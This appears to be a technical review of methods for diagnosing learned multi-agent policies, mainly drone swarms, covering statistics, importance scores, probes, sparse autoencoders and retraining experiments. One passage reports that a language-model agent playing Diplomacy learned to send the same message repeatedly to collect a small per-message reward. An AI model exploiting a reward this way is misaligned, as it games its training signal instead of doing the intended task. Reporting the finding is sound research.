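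Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people and the answers on 21 others, recruited through university mailing lists. Everyone used both the new method and a comparison method, in an order that varied between participants. The comparison methods, adapted from work on single agents, treated each agent separately.

People answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the alternative, but they rated the new summaries higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The answers to questions did better. People made more correct predictions with them for all three kinds of question and rated them higher on all seven qualities.

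All tasks used grid worlds, and participants had to understand or predict behaviour rather than find a fault. Choosing a typical episode could also be difficult in a large swarm. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine agents, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so the "most frequent" diagram would represent only one episode.

The program in *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings of a robot arm into behaviours and graphs how often each leads to another, and to success or failure. Unlike MOHBA, it normally uses the policy's internal signals. In a test that came closer to diagnosis, eighteen people studied failures and chose which new training examples to collect. The researchers had already retrained the policy with each option, so they could score the choices.

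Participants reported 37.6 per cent less effort with the graphs than with videos, and 16 of the 18 picked the graph when free to choose. However, their decisions were no better with the graphs. By not choosing the best option, they gave up 0.9 percentage points more in success rate with the graphs than with videos, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Rules for comparing flights

Once engineers have categories, they can count how often each occurs in two sets of flights. To compare the counts, they need to identify the experimental unit, which *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. In a comparison of launch pads, the unit is the flight, because an engineer can choose a pad for each flight but not for each drone within it. *Reporting animal research* describes a similar case, an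 experiment with 15 fish in each of 24 tanks, where the unit is the tank and the number of units is therefore 24, not 360.

Counting drones instead of flights can produce a false finding. Suppose all eight drones circle in 3 of 5 flights from one pad and in 1 of 5 from another. If the pad made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 52 per cent of the time. An engineer who counts drones compares 24 of 40 with 8 of 40, and the same calculation gives less than 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) found it in 46 per cent of a sample of animal studies.

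The unit can also be larger than a flight, such as a whole day if all that day's flights share the same wind. For a claim about the training program rather than one set of weights, the unit is the training run.

Engineers should also define each behaviour before they look at the flights in which they will count it. Otherwise they can adjust the definition, even unintentionally, until the two sets of flights look different. If the categories come from clustering, engineers can find the clusters in some flights and count the behaviours in others. Whoever labels the flights shouldn't know which condition each came from.

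The number of flights also needs a rule. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn against adding trials after an ordinary statistical test finds nothing and then testing again, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Their own test allows repeated checks, up to a maximum set in advance. It can compare two policies, or one policy in two environments. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of testing to measures other than success or failure, which would suit coverage.

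Finally, making many comparisons requires a stricter threshold, because false positives add up across categories as false alarms do across measures of movement. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, a threshold of 5 per cent becomes 0.25 per cent. Comparing each of 100 checkpoints with the one before it would take 99 comparisons, so the threshold would be about 0.05 per cent.

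### A worked example

Suppose a delivery swarm sometimes gets into standoffs, in which two drones meet and both hover. The engineers define a standoff as two drones within 2 metres of each other that both stay below 0.1 metres per second for at least 5 seconds. They then record 20 field flights and 20 simulated ones, and count the flights with at least one standoff.

| | Standoff | No standoff |
|---|---|---|
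| **Field** | 14 | 6 |
| **Simulation** | 3 | 17 |

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. It takes the total of 17 flights with standoffs as given and asks how often chance alone would put 14 or more of them among the 20 field flights. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* flights from *n*, the probability is

Σ<sub>*k*=14…17</sub> C(20, *k*) × C(20, 17 − *k*) / C(40, 17) ≈ 0.0005

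Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives a *p*-value of 0.0011, well below 0.05. If standoffs were one of 20 categories tested, the result would still fall below the corrected threshold of 0.0025, but with 50 categories it would just miss the threshold of 0.001. The two rates differ by 55 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 25 to 73.

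The test supports the claim that standoffs are more common in these field conditions than in this simulator. It doesn't identify the cause, because the field flights differed from the simulated ones in several ways at once. They had real wind, real motors, late position data and perhaps a more crowded site, any of which could be responsible, alone or in combination.

The three simulated standoffs show that the policy can produce a standoff without real air or real sensors, although either might make one more likely. The engineers can also replay the recordings of these standoffs exactly.

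To test one suspected cause, the engineers could run 40 new simulated flights and add a delay to the position data in 20 of them, chosen at random. If standoffs were much more common in those 20 than in the rest, the delay would be a cause of standoffs in the simulator, because nothing else would differ systematically between the two groups. The engineers would still not know how the network turns late position data into a decision to hover.

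## Examining the policy network

People who take a third view of diagnosis examine the policy directly instead of inferring it from flights. Because engineers have the drones' network on file, they can give it any observation, including ones that no drone has met in flight, and calculate the command it would return. They can also read every intermediate number it computes.

The network's numbers are hard to interpret even when engineers have them. Even a small network combines dozens of inputs at once, and a printout of a single control step would be a page of decimals. Engineers can start by finding out which inputs change the command. If that isn't enough, they can look for familiar quantities, such as the distance to a neighbour, in the layers between input and output.

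### Dividing a command among the inputs

Suppose a drone's network commands a turn of 20 degrees per second when a neighbour approaches from one side and an obstacle lies ahead. An engineer wants to know how much of the turn is due to each. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its members, gives one answer. The inputs take the place of the members, and the network's output takes the place of the earnings. The share of input *i* is

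*φ*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out input *i*, including the empty group. The number of inputs in *S* is |*S*|, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the network has only those inputs. If the inputs are added one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* is then added. The share is therefore the average change that *i* makes over all possible orders.

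| Inputs available | Turn (degrees per second) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Neighbour only | 10 |
| Obstacle only | 4 |
| Both | 20 |

In this example, the neighbour adds 8 degrees per second if it arrives first and 16 if it arrives second, so its share is the average, 12. The obstacle adds 2 or 10, so its share is 6. The shares add up to 18, which is the difference between the full command and the command with neither input. Together, the two inputs add 8 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits that 8 equally between them. The obstacle's share is therefore 6 even though it adds only 2 on its own. An engineer who saw only the 12 and the 6 would not know that the obstacle has little effect unless a neighbour is there too.

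SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies this idea to the inputs of a trained model. A network can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other recorded observations and averages the results. It usually estimates the shares, because calculating them exactly for an observation with 54 numbers, like the one in Batra and colleagues' swarm, would require 2<sup>53</sup> groups for each input. The filled-in observations can also be impossible. For example, one might combine a neighbour's position from one moment with its velocity from another. The network wasn't trained on such observations, so it may not respond to them sensibly.

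*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP to a simulated swarm whose reward contains no term for grouping. Predators chase prey across a flat arena. When they touch, the predator gains 1 point and the prey loses 1. Turning and accelerating carry a small penalty. The arena either has walls, with another small penalty for touching them, or wraps around, so that an agent leaving on one side reappears on the other.

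Each agent observes its own position, velocity and orientation, followed by the relative positions and orientations of the six nearest predators and the six nearest prey, in order of distance. Its network outputs a turn rate and a forward acceleration. In the arena without walls, prey learned to align their headings whether or not predators were present, but they moved closer together only when predators were present. Prey circled in the arena with walls.

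The researchers calculated SHAP scores from observations of 50 prey over 500 time steps, using 100 randomly chosen observations to supply values for omitted inputs. The relative position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on how a prey turned. No input had much effect on its acceleration.

The two coordinates of a predator's position also received different SHAP scores, although they should matter equally in an arena without walls, which is the same in every direction. Mi and colleagues suspect that the recorded flights favoured some directions. They also note that a SHAP score depends on context, since predators at the same distance require different turns depending on their bearing. These doubts led them to look for another method.

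### How importance scores invite stories

Input scores have a longer history in video game research, usually as saliency maps, which are heat maps of the screen that highlight the regions with the most effect on a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about trained agents that other researchers had based on such maps. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

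They then tested some explanations themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps can highlight the tunnel strongly, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If it has, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight faded if they moved them one way and grew stronger if they moved them the other way, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

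In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's total reward changed in every case, typically because the agent died early, and the agent did worst when the score no longer changed in a regular order. The saliency of the score stayed much the same throughout, so the map did not show how the agent's play depended on it.

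A third impression was that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player. In a recorded game, the clearest correlation between distance and saliency for any of the five enemies was −0.275. When the researchers varied that enemy's distance themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't confirm them.

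They did not test SHAP, but its scores can also fit several explanations. If a neighbour's position receives a large share of the importance, the drone may be avoiding the neighbour, following it, or using its position to infer which ground is unsearched. The importance scores inside Batra and colleagues' network need similar caution, because a high score for a neighbour doesn't show how the drone will react to it.

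Investigators can test what drives a policy's behaviour by changing something and watching how the behaviour responds, provided the change is realistic and limited. Most saliency methods blur or mask part of the image, which produces an image the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and let the program draw the new image. They also warn against changes that alter too much, such as moving the player, which also changes its distance from every enemy.

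Setting a neighbour's position to zero in a drone's observation puts the neighbour exactly where the drone itself is, which can't happen in flight. It is better to move the neighbour in the simulator, which then rebuilds the whole observation. Even then, if a drone observes only its six nearest neighbours, moving one could bring a different drone into view, and engineers would have to check that it hadn't.

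### Mapping the policy's response

Mi and colleagues followed their SHAP scores with several interventions. They retrained prey with some inputs masked, using 20 random seeds. The prey still aligned and grouped without their neighbours' orientations, but coordination disappeared without relative positions. This shows that prey can learn to herd without observing which way their neighbours face. The researchers also take it as proof that position is the critical input and orientation isn't. But retraining produces a different network, and the original prey may have used orientations that the retrained ones learned to do without.

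In another test, the researchers left the weights unchanged but fixed each prey's acceleration at its maximum and let the network control only the turning. The prey still formed compact groups, so this policy doesn't need to vary its acceleration to herd.

Their new method, the Agent Response Map, shows what the policy would do at every point of the arena at a given moment:

1. Freeze the positions of all the real agents.
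2. Place a virtual prey at one point. The real agents can't observe it, so they don't react to it.
3. Work out what the virtual prey would observe from there.
4. Feed this observation to the trained network and record the output.
5. Repeat for every other point, and colour each point according to the output.

Each observation comes from a position that a prey could occupy, so the map avoids the impossible combinations of inputs that SHAP creates. However, a virtual prey also needs a heading and a speed, and choosing different values for these could change the map.

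The maps of turning showed sharp lines, with prey on opposite sides turning in different directions. These lines followed the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the area into one region per predator, each containing the points closer to that predator than to any other. Points on the boundary are therefore equally far from their two nearest predators. For two predators, the boundary is the straight line halfway between them. The rate at which the output changed from point to point peaked at about 40 near the boundary and stayed below 5 elsewhere.

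The prey also gathered there, settling at an average distance of about 0.05 from the boundary, in the simulation's units, when the predators were held still. When the predators moved, the boundary moved with them and the prey followed, returning to about 0.05 within 30 seconds after the predators stopped. Faster predators pushed the prey farther from the boundary and slowed their return. Prey following three standard rule-based flocking models, including those of Reynolds and Vicsek, settled at about 0.10. After a sudden push, the learned prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary, while prey in all three rule-based models strayed farther.

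Mi and colleagues conclude that the prey have implicitly learned the geometry of the arena and use the boundary as a target. A simpler policy could have the same effect. Suppose predators stand at 0 and 10 on a line, and each prey moves away from the nearest predator. A prey at 4 moves right, a prey at 6 moves left, and both end up near 5, although the rule doesn't refer to the midpoint.

The order of the observation may also contribute. The nearest predator always comes first in the list, so when a prey crosses the midpoint, the first entry jumps from "5 to the left" to "5 to the right". A policy that responds mainly to the first entry, as the SHAP scores suggest this one does, would produce a sharp line on the map there. One way to test this is to put a virtual prey near the boundary and swap the first two entries in its observation without moving the predators. If the turn reversed, the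 policy would be responding to the order of the list.

In either case, the map accurately shows where this policy sends the prey, which helps with diagnosis even if the network contains nothing like a Voronoi diagram.

The method also works on the critic, which estimates future reward during training. Mi and colleagues used it with robots that had to fill a target shape, either a star or the letter B. A robot earned 1 point when it was inside the shape, had avoided collisions and was well placed among its neighbours and the empty space around it, and 0 otherwise. For the star, the critic's values were highest in the empty middle at first, and the peak moved towards the edge as the middle filled up. The pattern was similar for the letter B, even with noise added to the robots' observations.

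This reward should produce a critic that values empty space inside the shape, so the result is reassuring but not surprising. A map of the critic's values shows where it has learned to predict reward, but engineers still have to check that the policy sends the drones there.

In a walled space, it was hard to tell whether a prey was turning because of a predator or because of the wall. The researchers therefore overwrote the nearest predator's relative position with zeros, removing any clue to its direction. The prey settled into steady circling without crashing or wandering, so they did not need the predator's position to keep off the walls.

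Mi and colleagues simulated both of their tasks in two dimensions and report no trial with physical robots. Drones also move up and down, and the airflow from one affects others. A response map for drones would have a third dimension, so a person couldn't take it in at a glance, although a computer could still calculate it easily.

In the search example, engineers could map the direction a virtual drone would fly from each point of the site, then move the launch pad and redraw the map with the other seven drones in the same places. They could then see whether the region of outward flight moves with the pad. Each map covers a single moment, so they would need to repeat this for several stages of the mission.

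### Networks that must name what they use

A response map shows what the network does with its inputs but not what it extracts from them. Some researchers make this visible by changing the design of the network. Grupen trained what he calls concept bottleneck policies. One part of the network, *f*, turns the observation into estimates of named concepts, such as a teammate's position or whether it is carrying something. Another part, *g*, chooses the action from those estimates alone:

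action = *g*(*f*(observation))

Training has to make the estimates accurate as well as raise the reward, so it minimises the sum

*L* = *L*<sub>reward</sub> + *λ* *L*<sub>concepts</sub>

*L*<sub>reward</sub> falls as the agents earn more reward, and *L*<sub>concepts</sub> is the sum of the errors in the estimates. The program can calculate these errors because the simulator holds the true values. *λ* sets how much the accuracy of the estimates counts. After training, an engineer can test whether the team depends on a concept by overwriting its estimate during a game and seeing whether the team's reward falls.

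In a cooking game where two agents carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup, Grupen overwrote everything that each agent estimated about its teammate. The reward collapsed for one trained pair that had divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes and the other carrying dishes. The reward did not change for another pair in the same kitchen, whose agents worked separately on opposite sides.

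Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the cooperating pair relied only on which way the teammate was facing. Grupen checked whether the choice of replacement value might have disrupted the network. He tried typical estimates for each of the four directions, including the one the teammate faced most often, and the reward fell in every case. When he removed orientation from the list of concepts and trained new agents, they relied on whether the teammate was holding soup. A partner that turned differently or carried soup at unusual times could therefore disrupt the team.

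To detect lazy agents, Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates of its own state, such as position and orientation. An agent doing useful work needs this information, so overwriting it should reduce the team's reward. The reward fell sharply when both agents were working, but did not change when the overwritten estimates belonged to an agent that never moved. When only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace, overwriting the idle agent's estimates had a small effect, perhaps because that agent got in the way. The size of the fall therefore indicates how much an agent contributes, which counting idle time does not.

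The same technique can reveal the division of labour in larger teams. In a game of capture the flag, one member of the red team lost reward when Grupen overwrote its estimates about itself, its own flag or the opposing attacker, but not when he overwrote its other estimates. Its teammate depended on estimates about every player and both flags. Grupen inferred that the first agent was defending and its teammate was attacking, and recordings of the game showed them in these roles.

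Overwriting can also show that apparent coordination between agents has another cause. In a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, overwriting certain concepts made two agents idle more and stay closer together, and their rewards changed together. Grupen then compared the effects of all the overwrites and linked those with similar effects. He found no link between the two agents' estimates of each other. One of them was relying on the river's pollution and on the orientation of a third agent, which cleaned the river. When it lost either cue, it ran into the agent it had seemed to coordinate with. Two drones that get in each other's way might likewise have no direct connection in their policies.

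In these games, agents trained to learn readable concepts earned about as much as agents trained without the concept term when *λ* was 0.5 or less. Above 0.75 their rewards fell, and at 5 or more they dropped to zero in every kitchen but the simplest, because training then did little except improve the concept estimates. Both groups had the same network, including its narrow middle layer, and differed only in the concept term. The comparison therefore measures how much reward agents lose by learning accurate concepts, but not how much they lose by forcing every decision through a short list of numbers.

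A network could also hide extra information in the exact value it estimates for a teammate's position, and use that information to choose its action. To check for this, Grupen replaced all the estimates with the true values. Rewards fell slightly, so the estimates probably did carry some extra information, but the agents mostly used the information the labels described.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related method, concept policy models, which lets an expert correct wrong estimates while the agents are running. In tests of the move from simulation to reality, replacing estimates with correct values offset part of the effect of the changed conditions. If the same correction improved a drone swarm's behaviour, it would suggest that the drones had misjudged their surroundings rather than chosen badly from accurate estimates.

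Concept bottlenecks are of limited use for a swarm that is already misbehaving, because engineers would have to train a new network, which might not have the fault. Engineers also have to choose the concepts in advance, so if nobody lists the launch pad as a concept for the search drones, its influence can only show up under other concepts. Grupen's experiments all took place in grid-world games, without drones or the noise and delay of real sensors.

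### Looking inside an ordinary network

Other methods work on a network as it is, whatever its design. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that researchers should use these methods more often, because engineers can apply them to existing policies without restricting how they build new ones. They suggest several uses in swarms, such as identifying which agents play similar roles and steering a swarm towards cooperation, but the paper contains no experiments. The experiments described below used a single game-playing agent, robots that handle objects, and language models, so they are not evidence that the methods work on swarms.

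A probe is a simple formula that predicts a known quantity from the numbers inside a network. Suppose one layer of the search drones' network has two units, with outputs *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. (Real layers have more.) Engineers record both outputs at thousands of moments, along with the drone's distance from the launch pad, and find that

distance ≈ 3*h*<sub>1</sub> + 4*h*<sub>2</sub>

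A probe is a formula fitted to predict a quantity, such as a drone's distance from the landing pad, from the activations of one layer. If the formula also works on flights that weren't used to fit it, the layer contains information about that distance, though the rest of the network may not use it. Probes also work on checkpoints saved during training, and Poupart and colleagues suggest using them to track when each agent gains or loses an ability.

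Activation steering can test whether the network uses the information. Engineers change the layer's outputs and let the remaining layers run as usual. At one moment the outputs are (2, 1), so the probe gives a distance of 10 metres. Adding 0.4 × (3, 4) changes them to (3.2, 2.6), for which the probe gives 20 metres. The observation is the same, so any change in the command must come from the change in that layer. If the drone turns back instead of flying on, the network uses something in those two outputs to decide when to turn. If the command stays the same, the information may be present without affecting that decision.

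This test has a weakness in the search example, because while the drones fly outwards at even spacing, their distances from one another grow in proportion to their distance from the pad. A probe fitted to those flights would predict both equally well, and steering would change both together. The engineers would have to fit the probe to simulated flights in which the two distances vary separately, for example because the drones start from random positions. A large change can also push the layer into a state that never occurs in flight, and the network's response to it may be unrelated to the drones' real behaviour.

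Poupart and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering changed the goal a single trained agent favoured. They suggest steering could also help a swarm divide up its goals, for instance by having drones take turns at different sites. If the drones share weights, the same change would affect all of them, so engineers who wanted to steer only some would have to apply it separately on each aircraft.

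A probe can find only the quantities someone chose to test for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can look for quantities that nobody specified in advance. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why a sparse autoencoder is needed: a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of many quantities and each quantity is spread over several units. The autoencoder is meant to separate these quantities in two steps.

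1. An encoder converts the layer's outputs *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, called features, almost all of which are zero at any moment.
2. A decoder uses the few that are not zero to rebuild the original outputs as closely as possible.

Training adjusts both to minimise

|*x* − rebuilt *x*|<sup>2</sup> + *β*(|*z*<sub>1</sub>| + |*z*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*z*<sub>*m*</sub>|)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. The total penalty is often lowest when each recurring quantity has its own feature. A researcher can then collect the moments when a feature is most active and look for what they have in common.

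*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looked for features linked to success and failure by training an autoencoder on 500 recorded attempts by a robot policy. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that robot policies need not contain clean, general concepts, so researchers shouldn't assume that the features will be cleanly separated. It identifies events in the recordings independently of the features, then scores the features against those events. Engineers could do the same in the delivery swarm by first defining the standoffs from the flight records, then looking for features that become active before a standoff.

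### Two tests of sparse features

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a game simple enough that they knew what a good strategy looks like. An agent must sort nine shapes into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules, and is told only whether each move is accepted. No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so a single rejection is enough to identify the right rule. With its weights fixed, the trained agent often tried one rule first and switched to the other after a rejection.

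Some features were clearly connected with this strategy. One became active at the start of games in which the agent sent a circle to bucket 1. The move succeeded about half the time, as one would expect if the agent was testing a rule. To measure such connections more generally, the researchers selected features for each shape and bucket. A feature qualified if at least 80 per cent of the decisions that activated it involved that shape or bucket. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5 per cent of the relevant decisions for shapes and in all of them for buckets.

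Of the decisions that activated any selected feature for a bucket, only 51.3 per cent involved that bucket, because the features made different mistakes and pooling them added the mistakes together. Tan and colleagues also trained their autoencoder to predict the agent's actions from readings taken as the agent made its choice, so some match between features and choices is unsurprising. They did not switch any feature on or off to see whether the agent played differently, so the features describe its strategy but may not drive it.

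In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that was learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation board game. They had a second language model read the game transcripts and used a sparse autoencoder to pick out features in that second model, rather than in the one they had trained. The method therefore sorts recorded behaviour, which makes it closer to MOHBA than to a probe, and it would need some substitute for text before it could work on drones.

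The analysis found behaviour that the reward curve had not shown. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message during certain phases of the game, and it learned to send the same message repeatedly. This habit spread to its diary entries, which it began to duplicate even though the duplicates earned nothing. In another comparison, the features distinguished a successful training run from a failing one at the sixth batch of games, three batches before their rewards diverged. One feature accounted for the difference, and it was active when the agent correctly used the command that ends a phase.

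Yan and colleagues then checked whether the features helped people. They gave 32 volunteers pairs of short excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with and without a description of what a feature had picked up. One description raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while another lowered it by 28. In an automated version of the test, 26 of 29 descriptions of grouped features had proved useful to language models. The researchers conclude that features that seem interesting and helpful can be "worse than useless to humans".

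A label such as "neighbour approaching" on a feature in a drone's network deserves the same suspicion as a bright patch on a saliency map. Engineers can test the label by switching the feature off in simulated flights where a neighbour approaches, then comparing the result with switching off other equally active features. If the drones stop dodging only when the labelled feature is off, the engineers have found part of the mechanism. They would still have to examine the training to find out why the network learned it.

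## Retraining with one condition changed

A fourth view of diagnosis is that engineers haven't explained a fault in the weights until they can name the part of the training that produced it, because training set the weights. That part could be a reward term, the range of sites in the simulator, the number of drones or a hyperparameter. To test one of these, engineers change it, keep everything else the same, retrain the swarm and see whether the fault comes back.

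### Repeating the original training

Engineers first need to repeat the training without any change, which requires the exact code, the same simulator version, all the settings and seeds and, if possible, the checkpoints. An update to the simulator can matter as much as a new reward. In *LEARN*, harsher and more variable simulated collisions were enough to ruin a policy.

Even with complete records, retraining may not produce the same weights. Training often runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which can add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. These differences can grow over millions of updates. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says exact repetition on GPUs is often impractical and recommends planning for variation between seeds instead. The realistic aim is to reproduce the behaviour rather than the weights.

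Engineers can train ten policies with the original settings and ten new seeds, then count how many misbehave. If most do, the settings reliably produce the fault, and the engineers can start changing them. If none do, either the fault depended on chance or the records of the settings are incomplete. The policy that flew shouldn't count as one of the ten, because the engineers picked it for its misbehaviour.

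### Finding the earliest checkpoint

Engineers can use the original checkpoints to find when the behaviour began. Suppose the training program saved 1,000 of them. Engineers load the 500th into the simulator, in conditions that trigger the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, they try the 250th, and if not, the 750th. Each test halves the range, so they need about ten tests.

This shortcut works only if the behaviour persists once it has begun. Omidshafiei and colleagues tracked agents during training and found that they sometimes switched back and forth between two habits. It is safer to test every fiftieth checkpoint first and then search closely around each change in behaviour.

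Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect clear changes in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in an open grid, and its behaviour stayed much the same for long periods, with fairly rapid changes in between. In one run, the agent began by moving up or left at random. Next it headed for the top-left region, where the cheese often was, and passed through the cheese if it could. It then learned to go straight to the cheese. A checkpoint from the middle of this run would look like a policy with the wrong goal, although further training corrected it.

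Not every run went through every phase, so engineers should look for the same change in other runs before they draw strong conclusions from its timing. For instance, if hovering begins soon after the training program adds obstacles, the obstacles may be the cause. Retraining without them would test this.

### Choosing what to change

Some developers of drone swarms already retrain with one reward term missing, usually to justify their design. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, removing the reward for flocking cut the success rate to zero, because the followers hovered where they started while the leader flew away. Without the reward for avoiding obstacles, the swarm still succeeded in 96 per cent of simple environments and 86 per cent of dense ones.

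The hovering followers show how a retraining result can mislead investigators. A search swarm that never left its launch pad would no longer fly to the perimeter, so counting only perimeter flights would make the change look successful. Engineers also have to check that the retrained swarm still does its job.

Trying several values of a setting can reveal more than removing it. *Sensor to Pixels* (2026) trained a swarm to gather in one place, with a penalty of 0.5 for losing a neighbour. With a penalty of 1, all the agents stayed still, apparently because any movement risked losing a neighbour. With no penalty, they gathered quickly and ignored lost neighbours. The swarm trained without a penalty worked reasonably well in one test with 10 agents, but its success rate fell significantly with 20. Engineers should therefore test retrained policies at the swarm size where the fault appeared.

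Engineers also need to test the retrained drones in surroundings where the changed condition can affect the result. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response* (2026) removed ten reward terms one at a time and compared the results in six simulated wildfires. In one wildfire, the drones found an average of only 0.6 fires without the discovery term, and about one when any other term was removed. In another, every version found exactly one fire. An engineer who tested only in the second wildfire would have concluded that none of the ten terms mattered.

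The same procedure works for the training sites, the number of drones and the hyperparameters. Any one of these can matter more than the choice of training algorithm. Li and colleagues found that hyperparameters mattered more in half of their tasks.

### Comparing across seeds

Suppose the engineers with the delivery swarm suspect that the drones learned to hover whenever they meet because the penalty for collisions was high. They train ten policies with the original penalty and ten with half that penalty, then fly each policy 200 times in the simulator. They decide in advance that a policy shows the behaviour if at least 5 per cent of its flights contain a standoff.

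| | Shows standoffs | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Original penalty** | 9 | 1 |
| **Halved penalty** | 1 | 9 |

By Fisher's exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction is

[C(10, 9) × C(10, 1) + C(10, 10) × C(10, 0)] / C(20, 10) = 101 / 184,756 ≈ 0.00055

Doubling this gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.001. The 4,000 flights don't enter the calculation, because the unit here is the training run.

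With one seed on each side, the same test gives a *p*-value of 1, even if the original policy shows standoffs and the retrained one doesn't. If the penalty has no effect and 6 runs in 10 produce standoffs whatever its size, a single retrained policy would lack them 4 times in 10. An engineer who tried five irrelevant changes, with one seed each, would see the standoffs disappear at least once 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>).

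Four seeds per condition can be enough if all the original policies misbehave and none of the retrained ones do (*p* = 0.03). Weaker effects need many more seeds. If the number of misbehaving policies fell only from 9 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, the *p*-value would be 0.30, and the engineers could not tell whether the change had helped.

For a score such as coverage, a standard formula gives the number of seeds per side:

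*n* = 2(*z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> + *z*<sub>*β*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> *σ*<sup>2</sup> / Δ<sup>2</sup>

Here Δ is the difference to be detected and *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds. For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. If coverage varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds per condition, and detecting 2 points takes about 100. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports similar numbers from its own training runs. It warns that *σ* must be the spread between independent training runs, because repeated tests of one policy don't measure that spread.

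Even five seeds per condition can give a misleading result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running figure ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A *t*-test found a significant difference between the groups, with a *p*-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a test based only on those splits could not give a *p*-value below about 0.008. The *t*-test's lower value depends on its assumptions, and Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show that departures from such assumptions can make estimates of error inaccurate.

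### Predicting goals from the training history

Engineers could avoid many training runs if they could predict what a policy will pursue in unfamiliar conditions from a description of its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions for agents that moved through small mazes towards coloured shapes. Each agent trained on one goal, such as a red cross, or on two goals in succession. The researchers then placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

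The main analysis covered 108 agents. Nothing in their training rewarded one choice over another in these test mazes, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, not counting near-ties.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. The agents also kept goals from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. So if a drone swarm trains in stages, an unexpected behaviour may come from an early stage, and repeating only the last stage might not remove it.

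An early goal could also hold back a later one. Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients, which represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape. In a simplified version, an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until the goal is worth 10.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
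|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red diamond | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

After the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 5, so the second stage adds only 5 more points. The agent then values crosses half as much as it would have without the first stage. In the full model, agents can also learn some features faster than others and confuse one feature with another.

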